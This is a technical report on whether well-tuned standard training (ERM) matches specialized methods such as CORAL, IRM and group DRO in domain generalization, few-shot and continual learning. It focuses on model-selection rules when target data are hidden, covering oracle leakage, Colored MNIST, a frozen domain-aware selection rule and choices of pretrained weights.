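# Tuned standard training as a baseline for domain generalization, few-shot learning and continual learning

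## Standard training and the methods meant to improve on it

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. The developer gathers labelled examples, chooses a loss that measures how wrong a prediction is, and adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over the examples. ERM does not account for where the examples came from or how later inputs might differ from them.

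Researchers have proposed many methods to improve on standard training in three settings. In domain generalization, the model must work on data from a source absent from training. In few-shot learning, it must learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples each. In continual learning, the data arrive in sequence, and the model must learn from new data without forgetting what it learned earlier. A paper that introduces such a method usually reports that the method beats standard training. This report examines the claim that much of the reported advantage comes from a weak baseline, and shrinks or disappears once standard training gets the same network, data, tuning effort and rule for picking the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the best-known test of this claim, a software testbed called DomainBed, and found that none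 of eight specialized methods beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average.

Whether specialized methods outperform well-tuned standard training matters to anyone who relies on a model under changed conditions. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on other hospitals' patients, and the vendor cites a special training method as the reason to trust it on the hospital's own patients. If that method has only beaten a carelessly tuned baseline, the hospital has little reason to expect more from it than from standard training. But a buyer who dismisses every specialized method will miss the cases where one helps.

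### A classifier at a new camera site

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, includes one from wildlife monitoring. Ecologists leave heat- or motion-activated cameras, known as camera traps, in the wild and use a classifier to identify the animal in each photo. The classifier learns from photos taken by existing cameras and then has to label photos from new ones. Lighting, color, camera angle, vegetation, background and the mix of species all vary between sites. The dataset has about 203,000 photos from 323 cameras, with 182 species to identify, and no camera appears in both the training and test sets.

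Each camera is a domain, a source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. The cameras used in training are the source domains, and an unseen camera is a target domain. Koh and colleagues distinguish generalizing to unseen domains from subpopulation shift, where every test domain appears in training but in different proportions. For example, a classifier of online comments may be trained on few comments that mention a particular religion but still need to classify them correctly. The usual measure for subpopulation shift is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Performance on new camera sites is usually averaged over the test data.

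### ERM on pooled data

Suppose there are $M$ source domains, and domain $e$ supplies $n_e$ examples, each an input $x$ with a label $y$. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. The average loss in domain $e$, also called its empirical risk, is

$$\hat R_e(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^e),\,y_i^e\big).$$

ERM pools all $n=n_1+\dots+n_M$ examples and minimizes their average loss:

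$$\min_\theta\;\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^e),\,y_i^e\big)=\sum_{e=1}^{M}\frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(\theta).$$

The right-hand form shows that pooling weights each domain in proportion to its size. Some papers use the name ERM for a slightly different objective, the plain mean of the domain losses, which gives every domain weight $1/M$. Two papers can therefore both report "ERM" and have trained different models. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of models that predict adverse events in intensive care, uses the plain mean and points out that it equals pooled training only when the domains are the same size, or when each example's weight offsets the size of its domain. With 9,000 patients from one hospital and 1,000 from another, pooling gives the hospitals weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while the plain mean gives them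 0.5 each.

### Penalties and weights

Most specialized methods for domain generalization keep this objective and alter it. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, write the common form as the ERM loss plus a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\hat R(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta).$$

The penalty $\Omega$ is large when the model behaves differently across the source domains in some specified way. The number $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss, so the method is ERM when $\lambda=0$. The developer chooses $\lambda$ before training, which makes it a hyperparameter, unlike the parameters $\theta$ that training adjusts.

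Loss on an unseen domain equals loss on the source domains plus the gap between the two. ERM lowers the source loss, and the added penalty is a proxy for the gap, which can't be measured without target data. Sener and Koltun argue that these two terms interfere with each other during training. A method can therefore narrow the gap and still do worse than ERM on the target domain. For example, if a model trained with ERM has 10% error on its source domains and 25% on the target, the gap is 15 points. A penalty that narrows the gap to 9 points but raises source error to 18% increases target error to 27%.

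Three methods serve as examples below because readers will meet them most often. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still compare all three with ERM.

**CORAL** (correlation alignment) works on features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input just before its final classification step. Let $\mu_e$ be the mean of the features in domain $e$ and $C_e$ their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The penalty adds up the differences over every pair of source domains:

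$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}}(\theta)=\sum_{e<e'}\Big(\|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2+\|C_e-C_{e'}\|_F^2\Big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The penalty would be useless alone. As Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, observe, a network could map every input to a single point, which makes the covariances match perfectly and leaves nothing to classify with.

Sun and Saenko designed their loss for a different problem, domain adaptation, in which the developer already has unlabelled data from the target. The loss compares the covariances of one source and one target, with no term for the means, and divides by $4d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. Later work compares pairs of source domains instead, and the details vary. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023), for example, averages over the pairs and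 leaves the means out. Such differences change the size of the penalty, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one implementation may be far too large or too small for another.

CORAL depends on the assumption that features whose distribution matches across the source domains will also match in the target domain and still predict the label there. This assumption can fail with camera traps. If most photos from one site show deer and most from another show birds, the average features should differ between sites, and forcing them to match may remove information about the animals.

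**Invariant risk minimization (IRM)** concerns the relation between features and labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces it with photos of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cow photos show green pasture, and in another 90% do. Green predicts cows well in both countries, so a model trained on the pooled photos may rely on it and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. The change from 80% to 90% is evidence that the correlation is spurious, but pooling the photos discards that evidence.

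IRM looks for features on top of which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every source domain. Taken literally, this means solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{e=1}^{M}\left[\hat R_e(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_w\,\hat R_e(w\cdot f_\theta)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2\right].$$

Here $w$ is a dummy number that multiplies the model's outputs and stays fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss in domain $e$ would change if $w$ changed slightly. If one domain would do better with larger outputs and another with smaller ones, the gradients are nonzero and the penalty is positive.

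An example from the same paper shows the difference from ERM. A cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$ with some noise, and $Y$ in turn produces $X_2$ with noise of variance 1. Both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $10/11$ in the first domain and $20/21$ in the second. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two domains gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/16$ and $X_2$ a weight of $15/16$. A predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in both domains. It fits the training data less well, but it still works in a target domain where something else sets $X_2$. If $X_2$ is fixed at one million, the pooled predictor is off by roughly 937,500.

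The assumption behind IRM is that some features have the same relation to the label in the target domain as in the source domains. The source domains must also differ enough to show which features these are.

**Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO)** adds no penalty. It replaces the average over domains with the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{e}\;\hat R_e(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{e=1}^{M}q_e\,\hat R_e(\theta),$$

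where the weights $q_e$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms agree because a weighted average is largest when all the weight sits on its largest term. In practice the weights shift gradually. After each step the algorithm multiplies $q_e$ by $e^{\eta\hat R_e(\theta)}$, where $e$ in the base is the usual constant 2.718 and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Take two domains with equal starting weights, losses that stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta=0.01$. After 100 steps the harder domain has a weight of about 0.73.

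Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed this approach for neural networks trained on data with subgroups. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains photos of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training photos show a water bird on land, so ERM gives that group about 1% of the total weight. Group DRO can give it most of the weight, provided that someone has recorded each training photo's group.

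The method assumes that the target is some mixture of the training groups. This assumption fits subpopulation shift reasonably well but fits a new camera site poorly, because a new site is not a mixture of the old ones. Arjovsky and colleagues also object that, under mild conditions, a solution to this kind of worst-case objective is a stationary point of some fixed weighted average of the domain losses. If a spurious feature helps in every source domain, as $X_2$ does above, no choice of weights will remove the model's reliance on it.

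All three methods use domain labels during training but predict from the input alone. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) points out that when the same input should be labeled differently in different domains, no model that sees only the input can be right in all of them, whatever its training objective. The paper proposes keeping ERM and giving the model information about the domain as an extra input, both in training and at test time. This works only if such information is available for the target domain.

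### Three settings and their baselines

"Standard training" means something different in each of the three fields.

| Setting | Data in training | What the test measures | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labelled data from several source domains, none from the target | Performance on the unseen target domain | ERM on the pooled source data |
| Few-shot learning | Many labelled examples of base classes, then a handful for each new class | Accuracy in telling the new classes apart | Ordinary classifier pretraining on the base classes, then a simple head for the new ones |
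| Continual learning | Labelled data or tasks in sequence, with little or no access to earlier data | Performance on all the tasks so far | Sequential fine-tuning, or fine-tuning with replay |

These baselines are related, but not all of them are strictly ERM. Pooled training in domain generalization is ERM because it minimizes the average loss over all the training data at once.

In a common test of few-shot learning, a model receives one labelled example of each of five new classes and must classify further images. The standard approach starts with pretraining, which uses ERM to train a network on a large dataset of base classes before turning to the new ones. The developer then replaces the final classification layer with a simple head and keeps the rest of the network, known as the backbone, which turns an image into features. One kind of head averages the features of the labelled examples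 in each new class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Unlike pretraining, this head does not minimize a classification loss. Another kind is a small linear classifier fitted to the same features. The specialized alternative to the standard approach is usually a form of meta-learning, which trains a model on many small practice tasks that resemble the test.

Continual learning departs furthest from the ERM formula. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as incremental learning from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. A standard exercise splits a dataset of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Sequential fine-tuning trains on each task in turn, starting from the parameters learned on the previous one, and adds nothing to protect earlier knowledge. Each stage is ERM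 on one task, but the sequence as a whole is not ERM because nothing keeps the parameters near values that suited the earlier tasks. The result is catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that the same network can learn two tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

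Replay mixes stored examples of earlier data into the current training. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the store and $\hat R_{\mathcal{M}}$ the average loss on it, a simple version at task $t$ minimizes

$$\hat R_t(\theta)+\hat R_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta).$$

A hundred stored examples may then carry as much weight as ten thousand new ones. If the store held every earlier example, with weights in proportion to the amount of data, replay would become joint training, which is ERM on all the tasks together. Researchers use joint training as a reference because it drops the constraint that defines the problem. Calling replay a baseline is also partly a convention, since van de Ven and colleagues count it among the six main families of continual-learning methods. It serves as a baseline because it is simple, requiring only a store of examples and otherwise ordinary training.

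The problem also depends on what information the model is given at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental learning. With the digits, in a task-incremental test the model is given the pair an image comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits. In a domain-incremental test it is not given the pair, but the question is the same for every pair, such as whether the digit is even or odd. In a class-incremental test it has to identify which of the ten digits the image shows. In the task-incremental case, using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, so a method that avoids forgetting is an improvement only if it also saves resources or increases accuracy.

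### What differs between two training runs

Two reported scores can differ because of the training method or almost anything else that varied between the runs, including the backbone. Much earlier work on domain generalization used ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the 50-layer ResNet-50 for their photographic datasets because larger ResNets generalize better. Comparing a new method on ResNet-50 with an old ERM score from ResNet-18 attributes the larger network's gain to the method. Pretraining can mislead in the same way if one backbone has learned from more or better images.

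A method may also beat standard training by chance. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it determines things like the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores. The hyperparameter search is usually random too, so a method may score higher because its search happened to find a good setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their whole study three times with new random choices of hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* separates the two sources of chance by using three seeds for the hyperparameters and three for the training runs, for a total of 540 runs across five methods and three datasets with four held-out domains each.

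The gaps are often small, and how large they look depends on the unit. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 63% is a gain of three percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. It is also a 5% relative gain in accuracy and a 7.5% relative cut in errors, and a paper can report whichever figure is most favorable.

Hyperparameter tuning is where methods are most easily treated unequally. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* draws the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from a range of roughly 0.00005 to 0.05 for every method. CORAL also needs a penalty weight, drawn from 100 to 10,000, and group DRO needs a step size between 0.001 and 0.1. ERM has no extra setting, so the same number of trials covers its options more densely. Each trial produces a candidate model, and someone has to choose among the candidates without data from the domain where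 the model will be used.

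## Choosing a model when the target domain is hidden

When training and test data come from the same distribution, a developer can set aside part of the data as a validation set and choose the model that scores best on it. In domain generalization, the developer has no validation data from the target domain. The developer can score each model on the source domains, but those scores predict performance on the target only for some kinds of shift between domains. Any rule for choosing a model therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, as CORAL and IRM do.

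*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* proves that no rule can avoid this for every possible target. For example, two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) may disagree about one photo, with one labeling it "deer" and the other "elk". If one target domain contains only this photo with the label "deer", and another contains only this photo with the label "elk", each checkpoint scores 100% on one target and 0% on the other. The source data are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only source data picks the same checkpoint for both targets and is wrong for one of them. Real targets are less extreme, and a rule may still work well for the shifts that occur in practice.

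Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that earlier work had wrongly treated it as a detail of experimental design. Some papers used heuristics that nobody had studied. Others did not describe how they chose hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a domain generalization algorithm also specify how to select a model, because the algorithm is incomplete without that. They also recommend that researchers who select models using the target domain label those results clearly and state a policy that limits their access to the target data.

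### Three selection rules

Training-domain validation splits each source domain into a training part and a validation part, pools the validation parts, and selects the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. DomainBed uses an 80/20 split. The rule needs only one training run per candidate, but it assumes that target data resemble source data. It has some theoretical support, since a known bound limits target error to source error plus a measure of how far the two distributions diverge. Low source error is therefore informative when the divergence is small. Pooling gives larger domains more influence over the choice. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* instead averages the accuracies of the source domains with equal weight.

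Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the move to a new domain. With $M$ source domains, the developer trains $M$ models with the same hyperparameters $h$, leaving a different source domain out of each, and tests each model on the domain it has not learned from. Write $\theta_{-e}(h)$ for the parameters that result from training without domain $e$, and $A_e$ for accuracy on that domain. The rule selects

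$$\hat h=\arg\max_h\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M}A_e\big(\theta_{-e}(h)\big),$$

and the developer then trains a final model with $\hat h$ on all $M$ domains. The assumption is that source and target domains are draws from one population of domains. For camera traps this is plausible, because a new site is one more site of the same general kind.

Leave-one-domain-out validation requires more computation. With three source domains and 20 candidates, it takes 60 training runs before the final one, while training-domain validation takes 20. It also chooses hyperparameters using models trained on only two domains, and those hyperparameters may not suit the final model, which trains on all three.

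Oracle selection chooses the model that scores best on labelled validation examples from the target domain. These examples would not be available in a real deployment, but the rule is useful in research because it shows whether the search produced a good model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm 20 queries to the target data, one for each hyperparameter setting in the search. They also ruled out early stopping, training every model for the same number of steps and evaluating only the final checkpoint. With these limits, oracle selection raised ERM's average accuracy over seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, because using the target data can inflate results and the query limit can lower them by leaving fewer candidates to choose from.

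The query limit matters because the best measured accuracy overstates the true accuracy more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose many candidates are equally good and their measured accuracies vary around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it is. If a researcher checks 50 checkpoints in each of 20 runs, the best of the 1,000 will look about 3.2 points better, assuming independent errors. If the researcher uses the same target examples to choose the model and score it, the reported result includes this entire overestimate. DomainBed scores the chosen model on different target examples, which removes the overestimate, but the choice still relies on information about the target domain.

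Oracle selection is still in use. *PEER pressure* (2025), which presents a method for training on a single source domain, tuned its hyperparameters on the test data, as earlier work had done. It also reports results with two validation sets that contain no target data. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that every method it compares against reported the model with the best target accuracy. Measuring that accuracy requires target labels, which the domain adaptation problem withholds. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, reports results under both training-domain validation and oracle selection, and warns that oracle selection leaks information and inflates results.

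An oracle result does no harm if it is labelled as one and readers compare it only with other oracle results. Leakage can also happen before model selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the problem does not cover pretrained weights. A backbone pretrained on millions of photographs has an advantage when the "unseen" domain consists of photographs.

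### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, introduced with IRM, shows how badly source validation can fail. Its images are handwritten digits, labeled 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, with a random 25% of labels flipped. A classifier that recognizes every digit by its shape is therefore right 75% of the time in every domain. Each image is also colored red or green, and the color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

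If the 10% domain is the hidden target, a classifier that uses only color scores 90% and 80% on the two source domains, or about 85% on their pooled validation data. One that uses only shape scores 75%. Combining the two does not help on the source data, because color is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. Source validation therefore picks the color classifier, which scores 10% on the target, while the shape classifier would have scored 75%.

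Leave-one-domain-out validation fails in the same way. A model trained on either source domain scores well on the other by relying on color, so validation never tests the model on a domain where color is misleading.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM and IRM on all three versions of the problem, with these accuracies on the hidden domain:

| Selection rule | Method | 90% domain hidden | 80% domain hidden | 10% domain hidden | Average |
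|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

ERM averages 52.0% under training-domain validation because it gets near-perfect results on two domains and fails completely on the third, not because it is guessing. When the 90% or the 80% domain is hidden, the 10% domain is one of the two sources. A given color then predicts opposite labels in the two sources, so pooling them cancels most of the correlation and ERM learns shape.

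With the 10% domain hidden, the oracle found a model with 65.2% accuracy in IRM's random search, while training-domain validation chose one with 10.1% from the same search. The best model in ERM's search reached 30.0%. IRM therefore has a real advantage on this problem, but a developer who has only source data and uses training-domain validation gets none of it. IRM leads by 11.7 points if both methods use the oracle, and the lead disappears if both use training-domain validation. A table that compared IRM's oracle score with ERM's source-validated score would misleadingly show a lead of 18.2 points.

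Leave-one-domain-out validation probably scores low because it favors settings under which a model learns almost nothing and guesses. If the 90% domain is hidden, each comparison model trains on a single domain. A model trained on the 80% domain follows color and scores about 10% on the 10% domain, while a model trained on the 10% domain follows color in reverse and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. Guessing scores 50%, so it looks better than either. IRM can't avoid this, because it needs at least two domains to tell a stable relation from an unstable one.

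Colored MNIST also strongly affects the overall comparison of selection rules. Across all seven DomainBed datasets, ERM averaged 3.2 points lower under leave-one-domain-out validation than under training-domain validation. Without Colored MNIST, the difference is about 0.8 points.

The content of the source domains matters more here than their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When color agreed with the label in 70% of the new domain's images, accuracy on the hardest domain stayed far below accuracy on the others. When the new domain had the reversed correlation, the gap was much smaller.

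Another option is to change the validation set. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) first train a network to extract the features that distinguish the source domains among images with the same label. In Colored MNIST, that feature is color. They then pair each validation image with the image of the opposite label whose extracted features are most similar. A classifier that relies on color gives both images in a pair the same label, so it scores 50%, while one that relies on shape still scores higher. They also balanced the training batches this way and reached 71.2% on average and 69.7% on the hardest domain, without any target data. The method relies on the misleading feature differing between the source domains. If color agreed with the label in 90% of cases in both, the method could not identify it as misleading.

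### What a loss to ERM means for a penalty method

Since a penalty method becomes ERM at $\lambda=0$, its options include every ERM model. Let $T(\lambda,h)$ be the target accuracy that results from penalty weight $\lambda$ and other hyperparameters $h$. Then

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0,\;h}T(\lambda,h)\;\ge\;\max_h\,T(0,h).$$

The best model the penalty method can produce is at least as good as the best ERM model. So if the method does worse than ERM even though its search covered values of $\lambda$ near zero, the penalty alone can't explain the result. Either the selection rule failed to pick a better candidate, or the search didn't produce one, perhaps because it tried too few small values of $\lambda$, combined them with a poor learning rate, or drew a bad seed.

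Oracle results help to separate these explanations. On DomainNet, a large dataset of images in six visual styles, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 35.7% accuracy for IRM and 41.2% for ERM under training-domain validation, and 36.0% and 41.6% under oracle selection. Even selection with target labels yielded no IRM model that matched ERM, which suggests that the search was at fault. IRM's $\lambda$ was sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000, so only about three trials in 20 had a value below 1. Those few also needed a good learning rate and batch size, and even the smallest weight, 0.1, does not reduce IRM to ERM. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, the search produced good candidates but the selection rule failed to pick them.

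A tie between ERM and a penalty method is also harder to interpret under training-domain validation. This rule measures how much a penalty lowers source accuracy but not how much it improves target accuracy, so it tends to pick small values of $\lambda$ and models close to ERM. Two equal scores may then come from nearly identical models, and so provide little evidence about what a stronger penalty could do. A developer who has to use this rule anyway still gets no improvement over ERM.

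*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) measures how much performance is lost by selecting checkpoints with source validation. In each training run, it compares the checkpoint with the best source accuracy to the one with the best target accuracy. The best-performing systems changed the training objective, initial weights and network architecture together. On new datasets, they beat ERM by 2.31 points with source-selected checkpoints and by 4.31 points with target-selected ones. On new phone positions, the gains were 2.00 and 7.61 points. For one network, the average result on new datasets was 1.03 points below ERM with source-selected checkpoints and 2.80 points above it with target-selected ones. The target-selected gains are an upper bound, since the same target labels were used to select and score each checkpoint. Still, there is room for a better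 source-only selection rule to improve on source validation.

### Zaveri's test of a domain-aware rule

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether selection rules that leave out whole source domains lead to better hyperparameters. Each comparison used the same training method and varied only the selection rule. A preliminary experiment used PACS, a set of images of seven classes in four visual styles, and a collection of product reviews from four categories. Each search tried 100 hyperparameter configurations. In one arm, Zaveri selected the configuration with the best training-domain validation score, and in the other, the one with the highest average of the mean and minimum leave-one-domain-out accuracies.

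With the study's main search method, the domain-aware score changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on the images (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). It also needed three training runs per configuration, while training-domain validation needed one. All accuracies are balanced, meaning that they are the mean of the per-class accuracies.

The main experiment separated the design of a rule from its test. A rule can use only source data when it runs and still owe its form to target data, if its designer tried several versions on a benchmark and kept the one with the best target results. Zaveri therefore used two datasets for development, VLCS (photos from four collections) and Office-Home (objects in four visual styles). For each of their eight target domains, Zaveri trained the same 64 configurations and measured all of them on the target. These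 results led to one rule with two steps:

1. Keep the 16 configurations with the best training-domain validation scores.
2. Among these, choose the one with the highest mean leave-one-domain-out accuracy minus the standard deviation of that accuracy across the source domains.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean favors configurations that work about equally well across domains. A configuration that scores 70% on each of three left-out domains gets 70. Another that scores 80%, 75% and 60% has a slightly higher mean, 71.7, but a standard deviation of 8.5, so it gets 63.2. Zaveri computed this score for three training seeds and averaged the results.

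Zaveri then froze the rule before training or testing anything on two more datasets, TerraIncognita (camera-trap photos from four locations) and SVIRO (synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models), which together gave 14 target domains. For each domain, Zaveri used both the frozen rule and plain training-domain validation to choose from the same 64 configurations, so neither method could benefit from a luckier search. Zaveri retrained each chosen configuration on all the source data with five seeds and tested it on the target.

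The frozen rule gained 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. The average gives equal weight to TerraIncognita, where the rule gained 0.444 points, and SVIRO, where it lost 0.251. Weighting every target domain equally would give a loss of about 0.05 points. Results on single targets varied much more, including a gain of 2.7 points on one camera location and a loss of 4.3 on one car model. In all 14 cases the rule's choice had a better leave-one-domain-out score than the alternative, as the design intended, including the nine where it did worse on the target. Selection took 7,584 training runs in total, against 2,688 for training-domain validation alone.

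This does not establish that the two rules are equivalent. Showing equivalence requires setting a margin in advance, for example half a point in either direction, and then finding an interval that lies inside it. Zaveri set no margin, and this interval extends past a half-point margin on both sides. The data are compatible with a true gain of 0.9 points, which would be worth having, and with a loss of 0.6.

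The result also doesn't show that domain-aware selection fails in general. Five wins and nine losses is weak evidence, since 14 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. The experiment tested one rule on two datasets, using a single backbone (ResNet-18 with most layers frozen) and only 200 training steps per run. Training noise was also large relative to the effect. When only the seed changed, a typical configuration's target accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO.

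After the test, Zaveri compared nine domain-aware rules, including the frozen one, with training-domain validation on all four datasets. None met the study's criteria for a further test, so Zaveri kept training-domain validation. It may be hard to beat because its choices are already close to the best. In the development data from VLCS and Office-Home, where the target accuracy of all 64 configurations is known, its choices averaged 0.94 points below the best configuration, compared with 2.06 points when choosing by mean leave-one-domain-out accuracy. Training-domain validation evidently works much better for the shifts in these two datasets than for the reversed correlation in Colored MNIST.

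### Other selection rules

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* proposes a rule for picking a checkpoint within one training run. The rule keeps the checkpoints whose source accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best, then chooses the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable on the source validation data. In 360 runs on Office-Home and TerraIncognita, the rule made target probabilities slightly more reliable. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so this gain could be due to chance.

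The accuracy filter is essential when choosing a model by calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Without the filter, this method selected the untrained network in about 94% of the Office-Home runs. An untrained network is useless as a classifier but well calibrated, because it gives each of the 65 classes a probability near 1/65 and is right about that often.

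The same paper found that choosing checkpoints by leave-one-domain-out validation can improve calibration even when accuracy does not change. For ERM on Office-Home, it reduced calibration error from 11.7 to 9.3 points while target accuracy stayed at 65.8%. On TerraIncognita, the error fell from 32.3 to 28.6 points and accuracy stayed at about 46.2%. The extra training runs may therefore be worthwhile if people will act on the model's confidence, for example by sending uncertain cases to an expert.

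With a single source domain, no domain can be held out for validation. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) creates an artificial shift by altering the validation images. Validation on these images was better for choosing among six training methods than validation on unaltered source images. *PEER pressure* uses such a validation set as one of its two alternatives to the oracle. This approach assumes that the artificial changes resemble the real shift, which is more plausible for a change in visual style than for a change in which animals live at a site.

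Other rules require unlabelled data from the target. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes, gives more weight to source validation examples that are common in the target:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}.$$

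With enough data, this weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss if only the inputs change and their relation to the labels stays the same. Colored MNIST violates that condition because a color that usually goes with label 1 in the sources goes with label 0 in the target. No weighting of the source images can reveal this change.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compares several rules that use the candidates' predictions on unlabelled target data. One picks the most confident model. Another combines all the candidates into an ensemble and picks the model that agrees with it most, which works only if the majority is usually right. If most candidates rely on color, this rule will pick one that does too. The paper's own method can also use labels that a person provides for selected target examples.

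A team that can photograph a new site before deployment has good reason to use such rules. The task is then no longer strictly domain generalization, and a fair comparison must use the same rule and the same target data to choose among ERM's candidate models.

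## Building and tuning the standard-training baseline

A strong ERM baseline needs good candidates, because a selection rule can only choose among the networks that were trained. DomainBed is a useful first example of how to produce them. For each algorithm and each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and trained one network with each. For the photographic datasets, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 by replacing its final layer and continuing to train it on the source domains. They used 80% of each source domain for training and 20% for selection. With nine algorithms and three repeats of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

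Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM trained this way beat every earlier published result they compared it with. They suspected four reasons: a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful hyperparameter tuning and, on a dataset of rotated digits, the use of all the available images instead of 1,000. Other methods could use the same techniques, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out that some might then overtake ERM, so a fair comparison has to apply each improvement to every method.

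### Starting weights and augmentation

The developer first chooses the pretrained weights, since the same architecture can come with several different sets. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from four published sets of weights, all trained on the photo collection ImageNet. Average target accuracy over five DomainBed datasets ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%, and the standard weights from the TorchVision software library gave 66.6%. The best set came from AugMix, a training method that blends altered copies of each image and teaches the network to classify them consistently. The worst set had higher ImageNet accuracy than the AugMix set (80.4% against 79.0%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to target accuracy.

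A six-point difference between two sets of weights is larger than most gains reported for training methods. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) compared 100 ImageNet-pretrained models on five datasets and also found that the choice of model brought larger gains than the choice of algorithm. Every method in a comparison should therefore start from the same file of pretrained weights, and the report should identify that file.

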